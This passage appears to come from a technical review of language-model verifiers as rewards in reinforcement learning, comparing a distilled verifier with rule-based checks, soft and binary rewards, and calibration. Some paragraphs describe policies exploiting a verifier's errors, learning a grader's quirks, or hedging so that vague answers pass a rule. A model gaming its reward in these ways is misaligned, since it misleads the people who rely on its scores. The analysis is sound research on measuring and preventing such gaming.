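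On the same data, conventional reward models, which score answers without a reference, had the easier task of scoring the right answer above the wrong one. The best model tested did so for 78.0% of the pairs.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested strong models as judges without an answer key, by marking other models' multiple-choice answers against each judge's own. When a judge is wrong, this method rejects every right answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches the judge's. On the Helm leaderboard, which has answers from 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. As a result, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

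A correct reference largely removes this problem, because the judge no longer depends on its own answer. But agreement between people and models doesn't show that the reference is correct. The annotators in Huang's study marked each answer against the reference, as the models did, so the two can agree perfectly even when the reference is wrong or incomplete. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 16.4% of a model's answers that had been marked wrong were actually right, because the references were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

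### Do judges make the same mistakes?

Agreement between two judges is strong evidence that both are right if they err independently, but much weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. The figures from Su and colleagues allow a rough test of which is the case.

The teacher differed from people on 7.1% of the 500 answers and GPT-4o on 6.8%. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the models disagree with each other exactly when one of them differs from people and the other doesn't. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 13% of answers. But their kappa of 0.87, with the same 59% chance agreement, means that they disagreed on only about 5%. Both must therefore have differed from people on the same 4% or so of answers, which would be about six in ten of the teacher's errors.

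This estimate combines samples of 500 and 6,000. It also counts any mistake by the human annotators as an error shared by both models. Even so, the overlap is about nine times what independent errors would produce, and the two models come from different companies.

Larger studies of judges working without references point the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The average over all pairs, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts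 this into a number of effectively independent votes for $k$ judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.18$$

With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, independent votes. By the same formula, the teacher and GPT-4o together would be equivalent to about 1.26 independent votes, based on the rough estimate that their errors have a correlation of about 0.59.

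The nine judges in Kohli's data tended to make the same errors. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When all nine chose the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Majority voting did about as well as the best single judge on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and worse on another (77.7% against 84.2%). Asking the judges to reason first made their errors slightly more alike. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families.

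Ambiguous items, on which people also disagree, could explain some of this, but Kohli found only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label. On a second task, choosing the better of two responses, the panel had 1.99 effective votes even though it was right 92.7% of the time. Judges reach about that accuracy with a reference, so being that accurate doesn't make their errors independent, though it does make them rarer. A reference may also change which errors judges share, but Kohli's tasks can't test this.

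Language models that write out a verdict may share errors with other types of judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares them with decision models, another type of judge, on grading by written criteria. The two types agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The study lists several possible causes, including shared training data, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but could not separate them.

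Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they gave the same wrong answer, even after controlling for whether they shared a developer. A newer judge should make fewer errors than GPT-4o or the teacher, but a second new judge may be no better at catching the errors that remain.

For RM-7B, this makes the human labels much stronger evidence than the agreement between the teacher and GPT-4o, even though the labels cover 500 answers and the agreement covers 6,000. This also affects how progress is measured, because the teacher both grades the trained policies' test answers and supplies the verdicts their rewards are based on.

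### From a fixed sample to training

The answers in these tests are fixed, and the ExamQA references are only about four words long. The teacher and GPT-4o agreed almost as well on the school mathematics set, where the references are much longer, but Su and colleagues report no human check on that set. They also trained policies with RM-7B on two other datasets, where references can run to a paragraph, but they don't report agreement for either. One question asks how to connect a display driver chip to a liquid-crystal display. The reference includes the purpose of the chip's backplane connection, the fact that it goes to the display's common pins, and the numbers of those pins, 1 and 40. If a policy names the common pins but not their numbers, the judge has to decide which parts of the reference are essential. It rarely has to do this with a short reference such as "2.67; 1.73".

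The mix of right and wrong answers changes as the policy learns, and this alone changes how reliable the judge's verdicts are. In the earlier example with evenly split errors, the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and 88% of right ones. When 29% of the policy's answers are right, about 12% of the answers the judge accepts are wrong. At the start of training, when only 15% are right, 24% of accepted answers are wrong, and kappa is about 0.78 instead of 0.83, even though the judge is the same.

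A verifier's error rates can also shift as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi note that almost every published error rate for verifiers comes from a fixed set of outputs. They cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are more convincing. A reference answer should prevent some of this decline, and Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that verifiers with one decline similarly. They recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

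## Do policies trained with the distilled verifier answer better?

Policies trained with the distilled verifier, RM-7B, do answer better on ExamQA, the exam they trained for. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B answers 15.0% of the test questions correctly. In Su and colleagues' main comparison, the best policy trained with RM-7B answers 31.2% correctly. It's harder to say how much of that gain comes from the verifier, because simpler training produces part of it and the model that grades the answers is the one RM-7B was distilled from.

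### The main comparison

Every policy started as Qwen2.5-7B and made one pass over 30,000 questions, with rewards from rules, from the teacher or from RM-7B. It wrote four answers to each question, or eight under GRPO, which was unstable with four. Su and colleagues then tested it on the 6,000 held-out questions. These are the percentages correct:

| Source of reward | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
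| Rules, binary | 24.2 | 26.3 | 22.6 |
| Teacher, binary | 26.6 | 28.4 | 25.5 |
| RM-7B, binary | 27.3 | 28.1 | 25.0 |
| Teacher, soft | 30.3 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
| RM-7B, soft | 31.2 | 30.0 | 30.3 |

In the paper's headline result, the policy trained with RM-7B scores 7.0 points higher than the one trained with rules (31.2% against 24.2%), but the two runs differ in both verifier and reward type, since RM-7B gave soft rewards and the rules gave binary ones. When both give binary rewards, RM-7B leads by 3.1 points under REINFORCE, 1.8 under RLOO and 2.4 under GRPO. More than half of the 7.0-point lead therefore comes from switching to soft rewards.

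Policies trained with RM-7B seem to do about as well on this test as those trained with its teacher, though RM-7B is a tenth of the size and needs much less compute. With 6,000 questions, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, and only the 3.3-point gap under GRPO with soft rewards is larger. The margin doesn't include variation between training runs, which is unknown because the paper reports one score per setting.

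As a baseline without a verifier, Su and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to output the reference answers directly, with no reasoning. This raised its ExamQA score from 15.0% to 23.1%, exactly half of the improvement from 15.0% to 31.2%. Much of a policy's gain on ExamQA therefore probably comes from learning the form of the answers, such as how long and how specific they should be. In school mathematics, fine-tuning raised the score only from 43.4% to 45.7%, while RLOO reached 58.5% with rule-based rewards and 63.0% with binary rewards from RM-7B.

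The 7B policy's win over Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which the abstract stresses, is less impressive because the 72B model, which scored 22.6%, had no training on this exam, and the fine-tuned 7B model beats it too. The policy also beats DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which scored 21.7% on ExamQA and only 26.6% on school mathematics, where the untrained 7B model scored 43.4%. The 32B model is a strong mathematical reasoner, so its low mathematics score is probably due more to the test format than to its ability. Perhaps its long reasoning ran into a length limit, or its last line didn't contain the answer.

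### The teacher marks the exam

Su and colleagues used the teacher to grade the test answers, with a single verdict on each. The policies trained with the teacher or RM-7B had therefore been rewarded during training by the same model that graded the test, or by a close copy of it. They could have learned how much detail the teacher requires and which wrong answers it tends to accept. The policy trained with rules did not have this opportunity.

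Marking errors that affect all policies equally would not inflate the lead. Take the illustrative rates from the earlier example, in which the teacher accepts 88% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. A policy with true accuracy $t$ then gets a score of

$$s=0.88\,t+0.05\,(1-t)=0.05+0.83\,t.$$

Scores of 31.2% and 24.2% correspond to true accuracies of about 31.6% and 23.1%, so the true lead would be 8.4 points, slightly more than the measured 7.0.

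Training could lead the teacher to accept more of one policy's wrong answers. This would explain the whole lead if the teacher accepted about 14% of the wrong answers from the policy trained with RM-7B, instead of 5%. For the 3.1-point lead with binary rewards, 9% would be enough. Such rates are possible, since Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems.

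Some evidence suggests that the gains don't come mostly from the teacher's quirks as a grader. If they did, policies trained directly on its judgments should have gained the most, yet they did no better overall than those trained with RM-7B. This evidence is limited because RM-7B probably inherited the teacher's consistent mistakes. The 500 answers graded by people don't resolve the question either, since the paper doesn't state which model wrote them. A better test would have people grade answers from a rule-trained policy and an RM-7B policy to the same questions. Using GPT-4o as the grader would help less, because it seems to share most of the teacher's errors.

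### More questions help RM-7B and hurt the rules

In a separate test, Su and colleagues varied the number of training questions from 20,000 to 100,000. The preprint also gives results for school mathematics:

| Training questions | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExamQA, RM-7B | 30.8% | 32.4% | 33.3% | 34.6% | 35.0% |
| ExamQA, rules | 26.2% | 24.0% | 20.1% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
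| School mathematics, RM-7B | 63.4% | 64.1% | 63.6% | 64.8% | 65.0% |
| School mathematics, rules | 58.2% | 62.1% | 63.1% | 61.4% | 51.7% |

Training on five times as many questions raises the policy's ExamQA score by 4.2 points with RM-7B. With rule-based rewards, the score falls almost to the untrained model's 15.0%. More questions also mean more updates, so longer training, rather than the additional data, could explain the decline.

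The figures for RM-7B are less certain because they are inconsistent with the main comparison. According to the preprint, this test used RLOO with binary rewards and reached 30.8% with 20,000 questions, but the same combination reached only 28.1% with 30,000 questions in the main comparison. Either this test actually used soft rewards, or two runs of the same method can differ by almost three points, which is about as large as RM-7B's lead over rules when both give binary rewards. A difference of that size is much too small to explain the 18-point gap at 100,000 questions.

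On their own, a rule's false negatives should mainly slow learning, because a question on which the rule rejects every answer drops out of training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which repairing a rule's false negatives raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46, a much smaller effect than the one here. For the score to fall by nine points, training with rules must have reinforced something that the teacher marks as wrong.

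That may depend on the rule, which the two versions of the study describe differently. In the preprint, the rule checks whether the policy's answer contains the reference answer, while in the 2026 version the final answer must match the reference exactly. Both versions report the same main rule-based scores under REINFORCE and RLOO, so there was probably only one rule, and one of the descriptions is wrong or imprecise.

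The steady decline in the exam score might be due to hedging, though this is a guess. If the rule only checked whether an answer contained the reference, a policy could earn rewards by hedging. For example, if the reference is "increase", the answer "it may increase or decrease" would pass, but the teacher is instructed to reject ambiguous answers. The policy would then hedge more and score lower as it trained. If the rule required an exact match, hedging would earn nothing and the decline would need another explanation. For instance, the policy might stop reasoning and produce short, standard phrases that happen to match more often. The paper doesn't plot the rule's reward during training, which would help test the hedging explanation, because the reward should rise while the exam score falls if hedging is the cause.

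The abstract goes further than the evidence when it presents the decline as a weakness of rule-based systems in general. In *Nemotron-CrossThink* (2025), Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues trained the same base model with exact matching on questions from many subjects, for 650 steps of 128 questions each, or about 83,000 in all. The model improved on public benchmarks even when they removed the options from all the multiple-choice training questions, much as in ExamQA. Most of those benchmarks are themselves multiple-choice, so they could miss a decline in free-form answers. Even so, the steep fall on ExamQA may be due more to this particular rule and these reference answers than to rule-based systems in general.

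### Do the gains carry over to other questions?

Su and colleagues also trained policies on two other datasets, using 30,000 questions from each for training and 5,000 for testing. WebInstruct's reference answers come from web pages, and NaturalReasoning's come from language models. With RLOO, policies trained with RM-7B scored 39.8% on NaturalReasoning and 44.0% on WebInstruct, compared with 29.4% and 33.9% for policies trained with rule-based rewards. RM-7B's lead over rules was between 7 and 8 points with REINFORCE and about 16 with GRPO.

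These leads are larger than on ExamQA, but rule-based rewards were unlikely to work well here because many of the reference answers are full sentences or paragraphs, which a policy will almost never reproduce word for word. The paper gives no score for the untrained model on either dataset, so it isn't clear whether the rule-trained policies improved at all. The preprint and the 2026 version also report the same RLOO scores, but the preprint labels them as results from binary rewards and the 2026 version as results from soft rewards.

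Eight public benchmarks are more informative. The team tested the RLOO policies from ExamQA on them without further training. On the five mathematics benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 38.9%, compared with 49.6% after training with rules and 50.6% after training with RM-7B. On the three general benchmarks, the averages were 26.8%, 31.7% and 34.0%. The gap between the two trained policies is therefore 1.0 point in mathematics and 2.3 points in general subjects, compared with 3.7 points on ExamQA. Training with rules alone accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained model, including 10.7 of the 11.7 points in mathematics.

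The general benchmarks are multiple-choice, so marking them doesn't require judging paraphrases. The 2.3-point lead on them is therefore better evidence of improved answers than the larger lead on ExamQA. The lead is 4.1 points on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and 2.8 on SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, both policies scored 26.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

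### Other policies

All the results so far are for one base model. An appendix repeats the RLOO experiment with two others:

| Policy | Test | Rules | Teacher, soft | RM-7B, binary | RM-7B, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ExamQA | 26.3% | 30.6% | 28.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | School mathematics | 58.5% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ExamQA | 19.5% | 26.8% | 22.7% | 23.5% |
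| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | School mathematics | 57.9% | 63.0% | 63.4% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | ExamQA | 9.8% | 10.5% | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | School mathematics | 49.3% | 49.6% | 23.1% | 40.6% |

DeepSeek-Math-7B did much worse in mathematics when trained with rewards from RM-7B than with the rules RM-7B is supposed to replace. It scored 8.7 points lower with soft rewards and 26.2 points lower with binary ones. On high-school questions, it scored 16.8% with RM-7B's binary rewards and 54.2% with rules. On ExamQA, it scored less than one point higher with RM-7B's soft rewards than with rules. Yet Su and colleagues write in their limitations section that they "observe consistent trends" across Qwen and DeepSeek models.

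In mathematics, the teacher's soft and binary rewards both worked about as well as rule-based rewards for this policy, so the problem there seems to be RM-7B rather than model-based verification in general. RM-7B had learned only from a Qwen2.5 policy's answers, which may be the cause. Without a score for the DeepSeek model before reinforcement learning, it's unclear whether training with RM-7B made it worse or just didn't improve it.

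The results with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are less concerning. RM-7B beat the rules, but with soft rewards on ExamQA it fell 3.3 points short of its teacher. That gap is as large as RM-7B's best lead over the teacher in the main comparison. Verifier size can matter more in other settings. In a coding study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy's reward levelled off at 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier but reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

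### What independent studies found

Other teams have compared small model verifiers with better rules than the one in the main study. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a *hybrid verifier*, in which the Hugging Face rules check each answer first and a 1.5-billion-parameter model rechecks only the answers they reject. This keeps the high precision of rules and recovers some of the right answers they miss, but adds about 26% to training time. For DeepscaleR, a mathematics dataset, the model was a general reasoning model not trained as a verifier. For Skywork-OR1 and a general-science dataset, it was the General-Verifier from Ma and colleagues.

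Ma and colleagues themselves compared that verifier with the Hugging Face rules by training a newer policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, for 120 steps with each.

| Study | Test | Untrained | Rules | Model or hybrid verifier | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Five mathematics benchmarks | 38.9% | 49.6% | 50.6% | 1.0 |
| Su and colleagues | Three general benchmarks | 26.8% | 31.7% | 34.0% | 2.3 |
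| Huang and colleagues | Six mathematics benchmarks, after DeepscaleR | 41.0% | 55.0% | 57.3% | 2.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | Six mathematics benchmarks, after Skywork-OR1 | 41.0% | 58.7% | 60.6% | 1.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | GPQA-Diamond, after general science | 36.4% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 3.6 |
| Ma and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | 51.6% | 58.1% | 60.1% | 2.0 |
| Ma and colleagues | SuperGPQA | 25.4% | 30.1% | 30.5% | 0.4 |
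| Ma and colleagues | Mathematics benchmarks | 40.3% | 50.0% | 50.4% | 0.4 |

Policies trained with the distilled verifier lead in every comparison, but half of the leads are only around two points. The largest, 3.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, is a difference of seven questions. Huang and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each run, which makes small differences less reliable. A verifier that scored better in tests didn't guarantee a better policy either. When they trained a policy with a model they had fine-tuned for verification, it learned to exploit the verifier's errors, so it did worse than a policy trained with rules on two of the three datasets.

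Scores shouldn't be compared between studies, because the same untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, gets 22.1% on GPQA-Diamond in the main study, 29.3% in Ma and colleagues' study, 31.8% in *Nemotron-CrossThink* and 36.4% in Huang and colleagues' study. Prompts and sampling settings can evidently affect scores more than the choice of verifier does.

The rules that Ma and colleagues used missed most of the answers that Gemini had accepted, yet training with them produced 6.5 of the 8.5 points gained on MMLU-Pro. A policy can apparently learn much from the minority of right answers that a rule accepts. But the score with rules levelled off at about 58% after 60 steps, while the score with the model verifier was still rising, so a longer run might have widened the model verifier's lead.

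Choosing suitable questions can replace part of the verifier's work. Akter and colleagues checked answers only with rules, but dropped open-ended questions with reference answers of more than ten words and multiple-choice questions that make no sense without their options. Most of their general questions kept the options, so the policy could answer with a letter. Their best mixture of subjects raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over seven benchmarks from 44.8% to 58.1%. The same approach raised a 32-billion-parameter model from 54.3% to 65.8%, and to 68.0% when they kept only the harder general questions.

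ExamQA was also originally multiple-choice, so the main study could have included a policy trained with rule-based rewards on the original questions. That would have shown how much RM-7B adds beyond making up for the missing options. Akter and colleagues concede that exact matching is brittle, and their filter removes the long, open-ended answers for which a model verifier is most useful.

Training on many subjects also adds only a few points over training on mathematics alone. In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, a policy trained only on mathematics averaged 57.8%, almost the same as the best mixture, although it scored 3.6 points lower on MMLU-Pro. Ma and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on all subjects scored 2.0 points higher on MMLU-Pro and 4.4 points higher on SuperGPQA than one trained only on mathematics. A cross-domain verifier makes the wider training possible, but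 mathematics questions already provide much of the improvement in other subjects.

The matched comparisons in the table all use policies of 4 or 7 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the lead grows with larger policies. Huang and colleagues expect it to, since rules reject more right answers from stronger models. Work with newer policies suggests that a strong verifier matters most for harder answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained four models, including two from the Qwen3 family, on problems whose answers are equations, matrices or other formal expressions. They got the best results with gpt-oss-120b as the verifier, and describe a strong model verifier as crucial for such data. When rules and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether an answer was equivalent to the reference, people agreed with o3 in 94% of 168 cases.

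That verifier is far larger than RM-7B, so the result supports model verification more than distillation. In a second set of experiments, though, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a judge on answers from the policy it would later reward. Policies trained with this judge were better than those trained with judges that had learned from other models' answers. They were also better than policies trained with the larger gpt-oss-120b, which was only prompted to judge. This fits the DeepSeek-Math result, where a verifier trained on one model's answers failed on another model's answers.

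## Should the reward be a yes-or-no verdict or a probability?

More than half of RM-7B's 7.0-point lead over rules on ExamQA came from rewarding the policy with a probability, called a *soft reward*, instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Soft rewards seem to be the better default for short free-form answers, but they have shown no clear benefit in mathematics. They can also do harm if the verifier's probabilities are poor or the algorithm magnifies small differences between them.

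### Two formulas

A verifier that outputs a single token assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that for one answer it gives YES a probability of 0.62 and NO 0.31. The remaining 0.07 goes to other tokens, such as a lower-case "yes" or the first word of an explanation.

In the 2026 version of the main study, Su and colleagues divide the probability of YES by the total for both verdicts, and set the reward to 0 if both are zero:

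$$r=\frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES})+P(\text{NO})}=\frac{0.62}{0.93}\approx 0.67$$

In their preprint, Su and colleagues make the reward depend on which verdict the verifier outputs:

$$r=\begin{cases}P(\text{YES})=0.62 & \text{after a YES}\\ 1-P(\text{NO})=0.69 & \text{after a NO}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under the preprint's formula, the policy earns more if the verifier rejects this answer than if it accepts it. The difference is always the probability assigned to tokens other than YES or NO. That probability should be close to zero for RM-7B, because every example it was fine-tuned on ends in YES or NO, so the preprint's formula and the ratio should give nearly the same reward. It could be large for a judge without that training. If such a judge assigns 0.05 to YES, 0.50 to NO and 0.45 to other tokens, a rejected answer earns 0.50 under the preprint's formula but only 0.09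 under the ratio.

The REINFORCE and RLOO scores are the same in both versions, so Su and colleagues presumably ran those experiments once, with one of the two formulas. The ratio is the safer formula to copy.

### What a probability adds to a sampled verdict

Let $p$ be the ratio above and $c$ a verdict sampled from the verifier, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The average of $c$ for a given answer is $p$. Since the REINFORCE update is proportional to the reward,

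$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[p\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

On average, then, sampled verdicts and soft rewards change the policy in the same way. This is also true for RLOO, because its baseline is an average of other rewards. The soft reward only removes the noise from sampling the verdict, which has variance $p(1-p)$. This variance is 0.22 for the answer above and 0.01 for an answer with $p=0.99$.

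Statisticians call this step Rao-Blackwellization. It replaces a random quantity with its expected value given what is already known, which lowers variance without adding bias. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains how this applies to policy gradients. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves a similar result when the reward is the policy's own probability of the reference answer.

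The table below shows the effect on four answers to one question. The binary rewards here come from taking the likelier token.

| Soft reward | RLOO advantage | Binary reward | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.70 | 1 | +0.67 |
| 0.60 | +0.23 | 1 | +0.67 |
| 0.10 | −0.43 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 0.05 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.67 |

Binary rewards reinforce the doubtful answer at 0.60 as strongly as the nearly certain one at 0.95. If the verifier samples its verdicts instead, it produces the pattern 1, 1, 0, 0 only about half the time. In 40% of draws it rejects the answer at 0.60, which then usually has an advantage of −0.33. Averaged over all draws, the advantages equal those for the soft rewards.

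Always taking the more likely token changes the policy's training objective. An answer that the verifier gives a 0.51 probability of being correct gets the same reward as one at 0.99, and improving an answer from 0.10 to 0.49 adds no reward. Su and colleagues define the binary reward as a sampled verdict, but their table of settings lists no sampling temperature for the verifier. At a low temperature, a sampled verdict is almost always the more likely token, so their comparison of soft and binary rewards may reflect a change of objective as well as a reduction in noise.

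### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so soft rewards and sampled verdicts no longer produce the same average advantage. Suppose the verifier gives one answer 0.6 and the other three 0. Under RLOO, which omits this division, the soft reward gives the first answer an advantage of 0.6. A sampled verdict gives it an advantage of 1 in 60% of draws and 0 in the rest, which also averages 0.6.

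Under GRPO, the soft reward produces an advantage of 1.73, as would a reward of 1 or 0.06, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the scale. Sampled yes-or-no verdicts produce an average advantage of only 1.04. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) states the general rule that averaging normalized rewards is not the same as normalizing the average reward.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can do the most damage when every answer is wrong. Suppose the verifier correctly gives four wrong answers low scores of 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Binary rewards would all be 0, and the policy would learn nothing from the question. With soft rewards, RLOO gives advantages of about 0.03, 0, −0.01 and −0.01, which are too small to change the policy much. GRPO gives 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, so it reinforces the wrong answer that scored 0.04 almost as strongly as it would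 the only right answer in a group.

Binary rewards limit this effect. In a group of eight answers that includes both right and wrong ones, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.50, so *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) puts the distortion at a factor of 1.51 at most. The paper also shows that when the reward averages the votes of 40 people, a single vote can produce as large an advantage as all 40 together. One training run with such rewards diverged after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally once the team controlled the length of its outputs, so the fortyfold distortion is a worst case.

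Other work supports the concern. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's updates has a lower bound that rises as the variance of the rewards shrinks. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division made responses better and more varied when a reward model supplied dense, noisy scores, but had little effect when rewards were sparse and noise-free. The damage may not appear in accuracy. In *AlphaBet* (2026), where models learned to forecast events, the division made their stated probabilities steadily worse while the share of correct top predictions stayed about the same.

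The simplest remedy is to leave out the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the result is RLOO on a different scale. DAPO, another variant, drops groups whose standard deviation is zero. With binary rewards, those are the groups that are all right or all wrong. Soft rewards are almost never exactly equal, so the filter would keep the group in the example above. Another remedy is to divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch, as Su and colleagues do in their preprint. Hundreds of answers are then divided by the same number, so the division can't inflate the differences within one group.

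### Soft and binary rewards compared

Su and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of reward from the same verifiers. The table shows how many points the score changed when they switched from binary to soft rewards. REINFORCE++, whose results appear only in the preprint, is a variant of REINFORCE that adds techniques to stabilize training.

| Policy and algorithm | ExamQA, teacher | ExamQA, RM-7B | School mathematics, teacher | School mathematics, RM-7B |
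|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE | +3.7 | +3.9 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLOO | +2.2 | +1.9 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | +1.5 | +5.3 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE++ | −1.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RLOO | +3.5 | +0.8 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, RLOO | +4.8 | +2.1 | −0.1 | +17.5 |

On ExamQA, soft rewards did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by about two points. That is no larger than the unexplained difference between two of the team's runs, so any single comparison is weak evidence, but the direction is fairly consistent. In school mathematics, soft rewards did slightly worse in ten of the twelve comparisons.

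Both exceptions on ExamQA come from REINFORCE++. With that algorithm, the policy reached 30.3% using binary rewards from the teacher, the same score as with the teacher's soft rewards and plain REINFORCE. Perhaps REINFORCE++ already removes some of the noise that soft rewards would otherwise reduce. The 2026 version replaces REINFORCE++ with GRPO in its ExamQA table, and its claim that soft scoring "consistently outperforms" binary scoring is true only if the REINFORCE++ results are left out.

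Soft rewards should be riskiest with GRPO, yet GRPO shows both the largest and the smallest gain among the three algorithms in the 2026 table. These results can't establish whether the division did any harm on ExamQA, because Su and colleagues didn't run GRPO with soft rewards and no division.

The lack of a gain in mathematics is easier to explain, because most soft rewards there were almost the same as a yes-or-no verdict. Su and colleagues recorded 3,000 of RM-7B's rewards during mathematics training. Of these, 2,215 were below 0.1, 519 were at least 0.9, and the other 266, or 8.9%, were in between (the paper's text gives 9.8%). By a rough calculation, sampling the verdicts for those 266 answers would account for only about a tenth of the variance in the binary rewards. The paper doesn't give the distribution for ExamQA, where there are probably more doubtful cases and so more noise for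 soft rewards to remove.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested finer scores from another type of judge and also found only a small benefit in mathematics. A model rated solutions on a 20-level scale, and the score was the average of the levels, weighted by the model's probability for each, instead of the most likely level. These scores helped choose between attempts at difficult computer tasks, where judges that output a single score had tied in 27% of comparisons. As a reward for training Qwen3-8B on mathematics, they raised sample efficiency by a factor of only about 1.1.

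The 17.5-point gain for DeepSeek-Math-7B seems to have a different cause. RM-7B's binary rewards worked very badly for this policy, perhaps because RM-7B rejected many of the policy's right answers. If RM-7B gave right answers a 0.4 probability of being correct and wrong ones 0.05, soft rewards would preserve the difference, but binary rewards based on the likelier token would all be 0. Binary rewards sampled according to those probabilities would preserve the difference on average. The large gap therefore suggests that either the binary verdicts were mostly the likelier token or the binary run was unstable.

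Soft rewards from an unsuitable verifier can also ruin a policy. With the undistilled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the verifier, the policy's ExamQA score fell to 10.9% under REINFORCE and 0.3% under RLOO. Su and colleagues attribute this to the verifier's underconfidence.

Underconfidence would explain why GRPO did much better with the same verifier. If the only right answer scores 0.20 and the three wrong ones 0.02, RLOO gives the right answer an advantage of 0.18, while GRPO gives it 1.73. But underconfidence alone should only slow learning, since the right answer still has the highest advantage. For the score to fall to 0.3%, the rewards must have favoured wrong or unusable answers. The verifier's verdicts don't seem to be useless, because in the preprint a policy trained with it reached 58.8% on school mathematics, compared with 62.7% for the teacher. One possible cause is the preprint's formula,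 which rewards a rejected answer whenever the verifier puts probability on something other than YES or NO. Reading the answers of the policy that scored 0.3% would help to identify the cause.

### Does a score of 0.8 mean 80%?

A verifier is *calibrated* if 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other score. RM-7B's scores instead approximate how often the teacher would accept an answer, so the teacher's consistent mistakes distort them. Su and colleagues didn't measure RM-7B's calibration.

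Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured calibration while a policy was training. They work at FuturixAI and tested the company's own judge, a model with 26 billion parameters that receives no reference answer. They adjusted its raw probability $p$ with two parameters:

$$r=\sigma\big(a\cdot\text{logit}(p)+b\big)$$

Here $\text{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\sigma$ is its inverse, which turns the result back into a probability. The parameter $b$ shifts all scores up or down, and $a$ spreads them out or squeezes them together. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted both on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then froze them. For comparison, they took the probabilities of the answer options from an ordinary language model with the same base and calibrated them the same way.

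Each judge then supplied the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B with 100 steps of GRPO, without the division. To measure calibration error, the team sorted the policy's answers into ten bands by score and averaged the gap between the mean score and the share of correct answers in each band. The error was 0.074 for the company's judge and 0.141 for the ordinary one. The trained policies scored 76.8% and 75.5% on MATH500, up from 72.2%. The difference of 1.3 points has a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, so nearly halving the calibration error had no clear effect on the policy's accuracy.

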